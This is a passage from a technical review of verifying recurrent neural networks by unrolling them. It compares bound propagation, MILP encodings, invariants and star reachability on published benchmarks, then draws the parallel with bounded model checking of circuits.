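Interval bounds can prove that the output is at most 2 only through step 2, and the linear relaxation only through step 4. Splitting y_1 at zero removes the relaxation's error at that step. If x_2 is at least x_1, then y_1 − y_2 equals −2x_1; otherwise it equals −(x_1 + x_2). Neither can be positive, so a split step adds nothing to the bound. After splits at k of the t steps, the bound is (t − k)/2. A fixed number of splits therefore removes a fixed amount of error, but the total error still grows with sequence length.

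A proof for step 12 needs eight such splits, and a full tree of eight splits has 256 branches. In this example, proving one step at a time takes fewer branches. Two are enough to prove that a single step starting from z = 0 ends at z = 0, so 12 steps take 24 branches.

### Neurons that really change sign

In the two-input network, y_1 is unstable under any valid bounds for this set of inputs because x_2 − x_1 can have either sign. The output neuron is unstable only because its computed bounds are loose. Its pre-activation is never positive, but the computed upper bound is t under interval arithmetic and t/2 under the relaxation. An encoder using either method therefore counts two unstable neurons per step, while exact bounds would leave one. Over ten steps, this raises the limit on the number of case combinations from about a thousand to about a million.

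Running the network on sampled inputs can help show whether a neuron is unstable because its bounds are loose or because its pre-activation really changes sign. If the pre-activation is positive on one sample and negative on another, tighter bounds cannot stabilise the neuron, and only a split or a smaller set of inputs will help. If the sign is the same on every sample, it may still change on inputs that were not sampled. An exact solver can determine whether it does by maximising and minimising the pre-activation, but each of these problems can be as hard as the original query.

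Hosseini and colleagues first run fast bound propagation to fix the binary variables of stable neurons, which reduces the exact solver's work. They call this adaptive splitting.

### Bounding all copies together

A verifier can bound one copy at a time, using only the ranges from the previous step, or bound several copies in one problem. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compared the two approaches for networks that map a system's state to its next state and run repeatedly on their own output. The system's state corresponds to the hidden state in a recurrent network.

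Joint bounds are provably at least as tight as stepwise bounds for every method that describes each layer by its own set of constraints. The stepwise method first encloses the possible states at some step in a box or another simple shape, then lets the next copy of the network start anywhere inside it. Every solution of the joint problem passes through that shape, so it is also a solution of the stepwise problem. The stepwise problem has extra solutions that start from points no run can reach, and these can only loosen the final bound. The theorem covers MILP, the triangle relaxation and backward linear bound propagation, which starts at the output and works back to the inputs.

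Chen and colleagues found a network, approximating a two-dimensional oscillator, for which forward linear bound propagation gives looser bounds when it treats the unrolled copies jointly than when it treats them step by step. Forward propagation works from the inputs towards the output. On the same network, backward propagation gives tighter bounds when it treats the copies jointly.

The main experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to reproduce the motion of a controlled cart with a pole balanced on it. With the triangle relaxation, stepwise bounds became uninformative within eight steps, while joint bounds remained useful for 30 steps. However, the joint method took 161.3 seconds for eight steps, about 52 times as long as the stepwise method, which took 3.1 seconds.

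A second experiment added a disturbance of up to 0.05 at every step and used backward linear propagation, which relies on a weaker relaxation. The joint bounds were again tighter and took 2.22 seconds to compute, compared with 1.01 for the other method, but both methods became too loose after three steps. Joint treatment therefore removes the error from enclosing the states between steps but not the error from relaxing each neuron.

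Using a better shape in the stepwise method also closes part of the gap. On the oscillator network, Chen and colleagues replaced four-sided boxes with eight-sided polygons, and the stepwise bounds came closer to the joint ones. Good shapes are harder to find for systems with many dimensions.

### How many copies to bound at once

Many schemes lie between bounding one copy at a time and bounding all copies together. Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice for a given time budget. Their algorithm bounds one step, then two steps jointly, then three, starting from the initial states each time. Before each longer attempt, it estimates whether the remaining time will be enough to finish the whole horizon. If not, it covers the remaining steps in joint jumps of similar length. For example, if the search reaches four steps out of ten, two jumps of three steps follow. Jumps of four and two would end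 with a short jump, leaving a loose final range.

The algorithm treats the early steps most carefully because an error there passes through every later copy. With an unlimited budget, it stays in its first phase, so it bounds every step jointly from the start.

Sidrane and Tumova tested it on closed loops with feed-forward ReLU controllers, bounding each state variable with a MILP. The table shows their results for a simulated car with controllers of 100 and 200 neurons. The volume error is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of boxes around a million sampled runs. The radius error is the same ratio for the boxes' half-widths. Both would be about 1 if the computed boxes were as tight as possible.

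| Controller | Method | Volume error | Radius error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | One step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 |
| 100 neurons | Hand-tuned jumps | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 |
| 100 neurons | Automatic jumps | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 |
| 200 neurons | One step at a time | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| 200 neurons | Hand-tuned jumps | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 |
| 200 neurons | Automatic jumps | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 |

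The volume error looks large because it multiplies the errors in all the state's dimensions. The half-width matters more for deciding whether a neuron is unstable, and the stepwise boxes' half-widths were too large by a factor of less than two. The MILP treats each step exactly except for the car's nonlinear motion, which it encloses in piecewise-linear bounds. Most of the difference between the rows therefore comes from the boxes between steps.

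The method does not guarantee that a larger budget gives tighter bounds. It also assumes that solving time is proportional to the number of copies in a query, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially, so the method can exceed its budget on long horizons.

### Linear bounds back through time

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) brought joint linear bounds to recurrent classifiers, and later work still uses it as a baseline. It encloses each activation between two straight lines, or between two planes for the products in an LSTM. To find an upper bound on an output, it starts with the output's weights on the last hidden state and replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive or its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous hidden state and the last input. Repeating the substitution back through the time steps leaves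 a linear expression in only the inputs x_1 to x_T, and its maximum over the allowed perturbations has a simple formula.

The lines depend on each neuron's pre-activation bounds, so POPQORN has to compute those first. It does so in the same way, beginning with the first time step. Each later step needs its own pass back to the start, so the total number of copies these passes cross grows with the square of the sequence length.

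POPQORN then searches for the largest perturbation that it can prove harmless, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure. Ko and colleagues ran it on networks that read MNIST digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For comparison, they also ran an attack, which finds a perturbation that changes the answer, and computed a sampling-based estimate, which offers no guarantee. The table gives average limits on the change to any pixel for networks with 32 hidden units.

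| Network | Steps | Proved safe | Estimate | Attack succeeds | Attack ÷ proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

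The smallest harmful perturbation lies between the proved value and the attack's value. As the number of time steps grew from 4 to 14, the proved value fell by more than half, while the attack's value and the estimate both rose. Looser bounds are the most likely explanation, since a real loss of robustness should have let the attack succeed with a smaller perturbation. The comparison is imperfect because each row describes a separately trained network, and the attack may miss the smallest harmful perturbation by a larger margin on longer sequences.

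In another test, Ko and colleagues perturbed only one point of a pen stroke at a time. They proved robustness to larger changes at late points than at early ones. They attribute this to the drawing, since moving an early point shifts everything that follows. Looser bounds for early points could also contribute, because a late perturbation passes through fewer relaxed copies of the recurrent cell.

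Computing the bounds also took longer with more time steps. On a server with 16 graphics cards, bounds for 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

### Sensitivity over 100 steps

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* measures how the looseness of a joint bound changes over much longer sequences. It bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its inputs or initial state. Because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, the change in each neuron's pre-activation and the change in its output satisfy a quadratic inequality in every copy. The paper's method, RNN-SDP, combines the inequalities from all the copies in a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, and finds the smallest constant they support.

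The experiment used 100 networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For comparison, the researchers used gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs with the greatest magnification, which gives a lower limit on the true constant. At length 1, the average certified bound was less than 1% above this limit. The gap grew with length and then stayed at about 30% up to 100 steps. Both the bound and the lower limit fell during the first ten or so steps, as the influence of the initial state faded, and then levelled off.

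This result depends on the training procedure, which pushed the spectral norm of W_h (the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector) below 1 so that old perturbations fade. Without such a condition, the true constant may grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The study attributes the 30% to over-approximation that compounds across the copies, although a search that missed the worst inputs would also widen the gap.

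Interval bounds can grow even when the spectral norm is below 1. The two-neuron cell above has a norm of 0.85, yet its interval bounds widen by 20% per step. For a cell with 16 units and a norm just below 1, the spectral radius of |W_h| can be almost 4. If the ReLUs stay positive, the interval bounds could nearly quadruple at each step while the real perturbation shrinks.

The study also computed ranges for every pre-activation one step at a time and used them to tighten the limits on each tanh's slope. This reduced the certified constant by only 1.1% on average (0.8% for lengths up to 10 and 1.3% for lengths above 50), presumably because most of the ranges still included zero, where tanh is steepest.

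Random sampling underestimated the worst case. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave lower estimates than the gradient search, and the gap grew with sequence length because harmful sequences become a smaller share of all sequences.

### Splitting a few neurons

When joint linear bounds fail to prove a property, a verifier can split some of the unstable neurons and try again. Ryou and colleagues instead adjust the bounding planes for each property. Lin and Hong split neurons and measured how much this helps as sequences get longer.

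Their verifier first computes bounds with POPQORN. It bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the lower of which passes through the origin. This is looser than the triangle relaxation. For example, when the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, the lower line allows a state of −0.5, which no ReLU can produce.

If the bounds do not prove the property, the verifier ranks the unstable neurons with SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a network's output among its parts. It keeps the five neurons with the highest scores and splits them in time order, since tighter bounds at an early step also tighten the bounds at later steps. One branch restricts the neuron's pre-activation to between 0 and its upper bound, and the other to between its lower bound and 0. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each branch, and the property holds if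 it is proved in every branch. The verifier allows at most 31 splits per configuration, the number in a complete tree five levels deep.

A split in this algorithm is weaker than a branch in a MILP. It changes one neuron's range and the bounds that follow from it, but the inputs still vary over their full set. A MILP branch also excludes the inputs that would give the neuron the other sign.

Lin and Hong illustrate the procedure with made-up numbers for a two-step network. Before any split, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the strongest rival has an upper bound of 0.21, so the bounds don't prove the property. Splitting one neuron at the first step changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which proves the property without splitting the unstable neuron at step 2.

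For tanh and sigmoid, Lin and Hong describe a second rule, which picks the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. They used this rule for the LSTM tests.

The main experiments covered the first 50 test samples of each dataset. For each sample, ε rose from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, up to a maximum of 0.1. The verifier then tried splitting at the ε where they failed, and the sample counted as recovered if this produced a proof. A recovery therefore often increases the proved perturbation by only 0.001.

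The first dataset was CIFAR10, whose images Lin and Hong reshaped into sequences of 8 to 32 steps. The table gives the number of recovered samples. The plain bounds failed for all 50 samples except where the table shows a smaller number.

| Steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 32 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 32 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
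| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

With 64 ReLU units, the verifier recovered 64% of the samples at 8 time steps and 24% at both 24 and 32. The decline was less regular for the smallest ReLU network, where the verifier recovered slightly more samples at 32 steps than at 12 or 24. With 50 samples, chance can move a count near 25 by about seven in either direction, so only the larger differences in the table are informative.

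Recoveries were rarer on the second dataset, which consists of pen strokes of handwritten digits. With 64 ReLU units, there were 10, 6, 7 and 3 recoveries at lengths of 30, 35, 40 and 45 steps. With 128 tanh units, there were 3, 0, 0 and 1 at the same lengths.

Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the accumulated error in a longer sequence. In the two-input network, for example, k splits remove k/2 from a bound of t/2, a share that shrinks as t grows. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because it used a separately trained network for each length and every extra step added its own perturbation of size ε. The plain bounds may also have failed at different values of ε for different lengths.

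The LSTM tests used MNIST digits in up to seven time steps. The number of samples for which the plain bounds failed varied a lot in these tests, so the table includes it.

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

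Lin and Hong describe the number of recoveries as rising up to two steps and then falling. It rises partly because more samples failed at two steps than at one, leaving more to recover. As a share of failures, recoveries in the 32-unit network fell at every stage, from 88% to 68%, 36% and 16%. In the networks with 4 and 8 units, the share rose before it fell.

Splitting always took longer than computing the plain bounds, and the difference was larger for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier has to fit new lines to the tanh curve in every branch. The SHAP scores also took longer to compute for longer sequences, but checking the branches took more time.

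Lin and Hong list several limitations of their study. The first 50 samples may not represent the whole test set, and they did not repeat the experiments with networks from other training runs. The SHAP scores depend on random background samples, so the selected neurons could differ between runs. The method is sound but incomplete. Allowing more splits might recover more samples, but the computation required grows exponentially in the worst case.

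## Solver time in experiments with exact methods

Published run times for exact methods come from small recurrent networks, mostly with horizons of 20 steps or fewer. In the most direct comparison of encodings, each added time step multiplied the solver's time by between 1.5 and 4.3, depending on the encoding and on how many neurons bound propagation had fixed beforehand. Solver time also depends on the answer to the query, because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample but has to cover every case to prove that none exists.

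### Proofs and counterexamples for the pendulum

In 2019 Akintunde and colleagues timed their two layered encodings, Input on Start and Input on Demand, on the pendulum controller with 16 hidden units. They checked whether the pendulum leans less than ε to the left after n steps, for n from 1 to 8 and four values of ε. They solved the MILPs with Gurobi on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory, and every query finished. The table gives the times in seconds. An asterisk marks a property that should be false according to the calculation below the table.

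| Steps | Start, π/10 | Start, π/30 | Start, π/50 | Start, π/70 | Demand, π/10 | Demand, π/30 | Demand, π/50 | Demand, π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 5.79 | 0.55* | 0.25 | 1.07 | 6.09 | 0.13* |
| 4 | 2.58 | 7.22 | 0.38* | 0.37* | 2.18 | 5.36 | 0.18* | 0.20* |
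| 5 | 20.6 | 31.1* | 0.75* | 0.66* | 10.0 | 0.29* | 0.32* | 0.29* |
| 6 | 74.0 | 3.26* | 31.1* | 24.0* | 14.0 | 0.37* | 0.36* | 0.36* |
| 7 | 54.3 | 96.5* | 117* | 208* | 31.9 | 0.50* | 0.49* | 0.48* |
| 8 | 693* | 295* | 240* | 243* | 0.69* | 0.66* | 0.70* | 0.70* |

The calculation uses the equations of the original pendulum simulator. Among the allowed starts, the one that leads furthest left is upright and at rest, and the worst sequence of actions is a constant push to the left. Each step then has this effect:

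```
new velocity = velocity + 0.05 (15 sin(angle) - 3)
new angle    = angle + 0.05 (new velocity)
```

After three steps the angle is −0.046, the same as in the counterexample RNSVerify returned. It is −0.079 after four steps, −0.123 after five, −0.248 after seven and −0.334 after eight. The pendulum therefore passes the limit π/70 (0.045) at step 3, π/50 (0.063) at step 4, π/30 (0.105) at step 5 and π/10 (0.314) at step 8. For each limit, the property holds before that step whatever the controller does, and fails from that step on if the controller keeps pushing left. Akintunde and colleagues do describe a controller that lets the pendulum continue to fall.

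The times for Input on Demand fit this prediction. With ε = π/50 the time dropped from 6.09 to 0.18 seconds at step 4, with π/30 from 5.36 to 0.29 at step 5, and with π/10 from 31.9 to 0.69 at step 8. Each of the 16 properties with an asterisk took at most 0.71 seconds. Proof times increased with every step. With ε = π/10 they rose from 0.06 seconds at two steps to 31.9 at seven, a factor of about 3.5 per step.

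At eight steps, Input on Start took between 240 and 693 seconds, while Input on Demand took less than one second. According to the calculation, all four properties are false at eight steps, so this large gap is in the time spent searching for a counterexample. The gap is much smaller for proofs. With ε = π/10, Input on Start took 1.7 times as long as Input on Demand at seven steps and 5.3 times as long at six. Akintunde and colleagues write that Input on Demand was faster in all cases, but Input on Start was slightly faster in five of the 32.

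False properties were not always quick to refute. With Input on Start and ε = π/30, the solver took 31.1 seconds at step 5, 3.26 at step 6 and 96.5 at step 7. A MILP solver uses heuristics to choose its branches, so it can reach a counterexample early or late. A single time per query is not enough to separate the effect of a longer horizon from this kind of luck.

### Three encodings of the lunar lander query

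Hosseini and colleagues compared encodings on a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags in wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the craft's tilt stays below ε in either direction after t steps, for t from 1 to 10. They ran Gurobi on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per query.

The paper reports times for three methods: the layered encoding of RNSVerify, the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio, and the paper's own method, which adds bound propagation and adaptive splitting to the recursive encoding. This third method first tries to prove the property with bounds alone and calls Gurobi only if that fails. The table gives the times in seconds for ε = π/10.

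| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive | Recursive with bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 196.8 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 440.4 | 28.9 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1,829 | 59.6 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 8,295 | 83.5 | 55.5 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 113.5 | 80.0 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 185.8 | 107.8 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 340.2 | 211.0 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 767.2 | 289.6 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,784 | 453.0 |

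All three methods used the same network, property, solver and machine, so the differences in solver time come from how each method builds the query. With ε = π/30 and five steps, RNSVerify took 8,649 seconds and the recursive encoding took 78, a ratio of 111. For five steps, RNSVerify makes 15 copies of the controller, while the recursive encoding makes five.

Between steps 1 and 5, RNSVerify's time grew by an average factor of about 4.3 per step and the recursive encoding's by 1.9. Between steps 6 and 10, the recursive encoding's time grew by an average factor of 2.0 per step, or 1.5 with bounds and splitting. Solver time grew exponentially in all three cases. If these rates continued, the recursive encoding would exceed the time limit at step 13 and the version with splitting at step 18, so splitting would add five steps to the horizon.

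In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the recursive encoding took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds at ten steps across the three values of ε. The version with splitting took 396 to 553 seconds, which made it 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast. At six steps it was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Both gains are smaller than the one they describe for splitting at larger horizons, which is around an order of magnitude. The gain exceeded a factor of ten only in the first three steps, where bounds alone sometimes proved the property in a fraction of a second. After step 3, bounds alone never succeeded.

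At step 3, bounds alone proved the property for π/30 but not for π/20 or π/10, which is hard to explain because a tilt below π/30 is also below the two wider limits. The column headings may be in reverse order. A reversal would hardly affect the growth rates, which are nearly the same for π/30 and π/10. The times also show no sudden drops like those for the pendulum. At each step from 4 to 10, the times for the three values of ε were within a factor of about two of one another.

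The horizon a solver can handle also depends on the task. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a controller eventually swings a pendulum upright, searching up to 20 steps ahead. With one layer of 20 units, the searches reached 19 or 20 steps in 2,156 to 6,903 seconds. With two layers of 10 units, one search reached 18 steps in 8,626 seconds and the other three ran out of time. In a third experiment, two or four agents, each with two layers of eight units, moved towards landmarks for up to nine steps. Hosseini and colleagues report that solver time again grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

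### Proof by invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling the whole network. Their tool, RnnVerify, replaces the hidden state from the previous step with an ordinary input and limits that input by an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and remains true after every step. RnnVerify looks for invariants that are linear in time:

α_l (t − 1) ≤ state before step t ≤ α_u (t − 1)

For the accumulator with inputs between −3 and 3, the upper slope α_u is 3, so the limit on the old state at step t is 3(t − 1). This limit holds at step 1, where the old state is 0. If it holds at step t, adding an input of at most 3 gives a new state of at most 3t, which is the limit for the next step. A feed-forward solver can check this implication with a query that contains one copy of the cell. One more single-copy query, with t between 1 and 5, then shows that the output stays below 16 for five steps,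 since the old state is at most 12 and the output is at most 15. For a horizon of 180, the query would have the same size but a larger range for t.

When a layer has several units, their invariants depend on one another, and RnnVerify uses a MILP to choose all the slopes at once. The MILP contains constraints for every time step, but only for one layer at a time. Jacoby and colleagues found that solving it was never the bottleneck.

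The experiments compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify on a network that identifies which of 20 speakers a voice belongs to. RNSVerify could not handle the main networks in the study, so the comparison used a smaller one, trained for this purpose, with a single hidden layer. The inputs were 25 random points, each with 40 numbers and repeated unchanged at every step. A perturbation could change each number by up to 0.01 at each step, and the tools checked whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the winner at step T. Up to 20 steps, both tools returned UNSAT every time, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. In a separate test with 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had returned no answer after 24 hours.

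The 24 hours come from one inefficient way of unrolling. A single layered unrolling of 180 steps must carry 180 × 179/2 = 16,110 input vectors to later layers. With Input on Demand and 40 numbers per vector, this is 644,400 values, and the recursive encoding needs none of them. If the tool also rebuilt the network at every step, as it does for a closed loop, the query contained 16,290 copies of the cell instead of 180. The recursive encoding appeared three years later, so the comparison could not include it.

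A better encoding might still have failed. At the lowest growth rate measured for the lunar lander, a factor of 1.5 per step, going from 10 steps to 180 would multiply solver time by about 10^30. But growth that fast requires many unstable neurons at every step. If the perturbation were too small to change any neuron's sign, and the bounds were tight enough to show this, the 180-step query would reduce to one linear programme for each rival speaker.

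RnnVerify gains speed by giving up completeness. Jacoby and colleagues ran it on six larger networks of about 220 neurons, each with one or two recurrent layers followed by five feed-forward layers of 32 neurons. Horizons from 2 to 20 gave 2,850 queries. The tool finished all of them on a six-core machine, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919 and left 931 undecided. The table totals the results by network.

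| Recurrent units | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 475 | 0 |
| 4 | 336 | 139 |
| 4 + 2 | 329 | 146 |
| 4 + 4 | 240 | 235 |
| 8 | 64 | 411 |

For the network with one layer of eight recurrent units, RnnVerify proved all 25 points at two steps, five at three steps and only two at each horizon from four steps on. Four copies of that layer contain only 32 recurrent ReLUs, so the invariants fail at horizons where the unrolled query still takes little solver time. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep widening with the time step t, while the neurons' actual values usually grow little. Some of the undecided properties may also be false, since a proof attempt can fail because the property is false or because the invariant is too weak.

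Invariants can also come from exact reachable sets. Hosseini and colleagues computed the states reachable after each step and stopped once a step added no new ones, which proves a property for every horizon. In a second search, they started with all states and applied the system's update until every remaining state met the limits. With these searches, they proved that a controller with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. Each of the four proofs took between 5 and 12 seconds and needed at most two steps. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, two of the four queries timed out.

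### Counting the cases that occur

A branch-and-bound solver may skip most combinations of ReLU cases, so its run time is not a measure of how many can occur. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations that can occur for the small speaker network and the same 25 points.

Their method represents a set of states as a star, which contains every point formed by adding a weighted sum of direction vectors to a centre, with linear constraints on the coefficients. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms the centre and the vectors, and each new input adds its own vectors and coefficients. When a neuron's pre-activation can have either sign, the method splits the star in two, keeping the neuron's value in one part and setting it to zero in the other. Every operation is exact, so the final stars together contain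 exactly the outputs that the network can produce.

Tran and colleagues describe this as avoiding unrolling. The method never builds an unrolled network, but each star keeps separate weights for the inputs of every earlier step, so it has 800 weights after 20 steps with 40 inputs each. A star therefore holds about the same information as the unrolled query with one fixed activation pattern. In the worst case there are 2^(hT + o) stars for h hidden units and o outputs. The table gives the number of stars for five of the 25 points.

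| Point | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | Time at 20 steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22.4 |
| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 162 |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 378 |

Ten of the 25 points still had a single star at 20 steps, and each of those took at most 0.03 seconds. The counts for point 10 match doubling every second step. The counts for point 24 are Fibonacci numbers five places apart, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.62 per step. Such numbers would arise, for example, if a neuron could be in either case at each step, but never in a particular one of them twice in a row.

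The network and the perturbation size are the same for every point, so only the input's position determines whether the number of cases explodes. Averages are misleading because a few points take most of the time. At 20 steps, the mean time was 24.8 seconds and the median 0.18 seconds, and points 21 and 24 accounted for 87% of the total. Time can grow faster than the number of stars because each star also gains variables and constraints. For point 24, going from 15 to 20 steps multiplied the number of stars by 11 and the time by 20.

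On average, the exact star method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps. It computes every star before checking the property, so it cannot stop early when a counterexample exists, but it can return the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one.

### Conflicting answers on the speaker network

At 20 steps, Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 points on the small network, whereas Jacoby and colleagues had reported proofs for all 25. Both results can be true, because Jacoby and colleagues tested only whether the runner-up could overtake the winner, while Tran and colleagues looked for any change of speaker, and a third speaker could overtake both. The exact method RNSVerify also found no counterexample to the narrower property.

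Tran and colleagues nevertheless doubt RnnVerify's answers. When they raised the permitted perturbation from 0.01 to 1, the tool still reported all 25 points as robust. Running the network on their counterexamples could help test this doubt. If the runner-up output scores higher than the original top output on any of them, RnnVerify's proof for that point is wrong.

Tran and colleagues also ran a faster, incomplete version of their method on the six larger networks. This version encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle instead of cutting the star. The table gives the number of points, out of 25, proved robust at 20 steps and the average time.

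| Recurrent units | RnnVerify, proved | RnnVerify, time (s) | Approximate stars, proved | Approximate stars, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5.0 | 23 | 0.08 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 8.3 | 9 | 92 |
| 4 | 12 | 151 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 4 + 2 | 15 | 14.1 | 18 | 14.3 |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 2.6 | 21 | 509 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.4 | 17 | 10.6 |

According to the abstract, the approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools. For the network with four units, it was about 1,100 times as fast as RnnVerify at 20 steps, but for the network with two layers of four units, it took about 200 times as long. The solver computes exact ranges for the unstable neurons with linear programmes, which grow with the horizon. Skipping these programmes cut the time for the two-layer network from 509 seconds to 0.43 seconds, but also cut the number of proofs from 21 to 12.

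The approximate stars proved more points than RnnVerify on the four larger networks, even though each proof had to rule out every other speaker. Over horizons 2 to 20, the detailed results add up to 1,666 proofs for the stars and 968 for RnnVerify, but the paper's text gives 1,672 and 1,241. The lower figure for RnnVerify is probably right, since it differs by only one from the total in Jacoby and colleagues' own results.

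### The missing common benchmark

Run times from different studies are hard to compare because the machines ranged from a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory to a 16-core workstation with 256 GB, and no two groups checked quite the same property. The annual VNN-COMP contest removes most of these differences for other kinds of network. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 eight teams ran their tools on cloud machines of equal cost and had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. There were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. However, the contest's 2026 overview includes no recurrent networks, so the contest adds no timings for unrolled queries. Some newer work on recurrent networks, such as Lin and Hong's, measures incomplete bounding methods rather than exact solvers.

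## The parallel with bounded model checking of hardware and software

Computer scientists were unrolling digital circuits twenty years before Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues unrolled recurrent networks for a MILP solver. A circuit applies one fixed rule at every clock cycle and carries a state, stored as bits, from one cycle to the next. Bounded model checking (BMC) copies that rule k times into one formula and searches for a violation within k steps. BMC theory gives conditions under which a bounded result also holds for all later steps, and early industrial results indicate roughly how many steps solvers can handle.

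### The formula

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), describe a system by a condition I(s) that holds for its initial states and a relation T(s, s′) that holds when the system can move from state s to state s′ in one step. If bad(s) marks the states that violate a safety property, the formula for k steps is

```
I(s_0)
and  T(s_0, s_1) and T(s_1, s_2) and ... and T(s_{k-1}, s_k)
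and  ( bad(s_0) or bad(s_1) or ... or bad(s_k) )
```

A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. In bounded model checking, it either finds a run that reaches a bad state within k steps or proves that there is none. Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the unrolled network.

| Bounded model checking | Unrolled recurrent network |
|---|---|
| State s_t | Hidden state h_t |
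| Initial condition I(s_0) | The constant h_0 |
| One copy of T | One copy of the cell, with the allowed range of x_t |
| bad(s_t) | The violation condition Q at step t |
| Bound k | Horizon T |
| Satisfying assignment | Counterexample sequence |

In a closed loop, the state is the pair of environment state and hidden state, and I also contains the range of starting positions.

T(s, s′) holds if some input takes the system from s to s′, so a circuit's inputs do not appear in the formula. Likewise, the network's relation holds if some allowed input x_t leads from h_{t-1} to h_t. All copies of this relation are identical if the allowed inputs are the same at every step, as they are for the accumulator with inputs between −3 and 3. In a robustness query, each x_t must stay close to its own original value, so the relation differs slightly from copy to copy.

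### A two-bit counter

Suppose a circuit should count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0, but its designer forgot the reset. It has a high bit a and a low bit b, and the bad state is 11, the number 3. The parts of the formula are

```
a_0 = 0  and  b_0 = 0
a_{t+1} = a_t xor b_t
b_{t+1} = not b_t
bad at step t:  a_t = 1 and b_t = 1
```

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its two bits is 1.

| Bound k | States along the run | Answer |
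|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00, 01 | UNSAT |
| 2 | 00, 01, 10 | UNSAT |
| 3 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | SAT |

With k = 2 the solver finds no error because the error needs one more step. Similarly, the accumulator's output first reaches 16 at step 6, so a shorter unrolling would miss it.

The solver has nothing to search for in this example because the counter has no inputs. If the counter advanced only when an input bit was 1, there would be eight input sequences for k = 3, and only 1, 1, 1 would reach the bad state.

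After the designer adds the reset, the run is 00, 01, 10, 00 and so on, and the answer is UNSAT for every k. Checking up to k = 2 is enough for a complete proof, because the first two steps visit every state the circuit can reach.

### Loops in software

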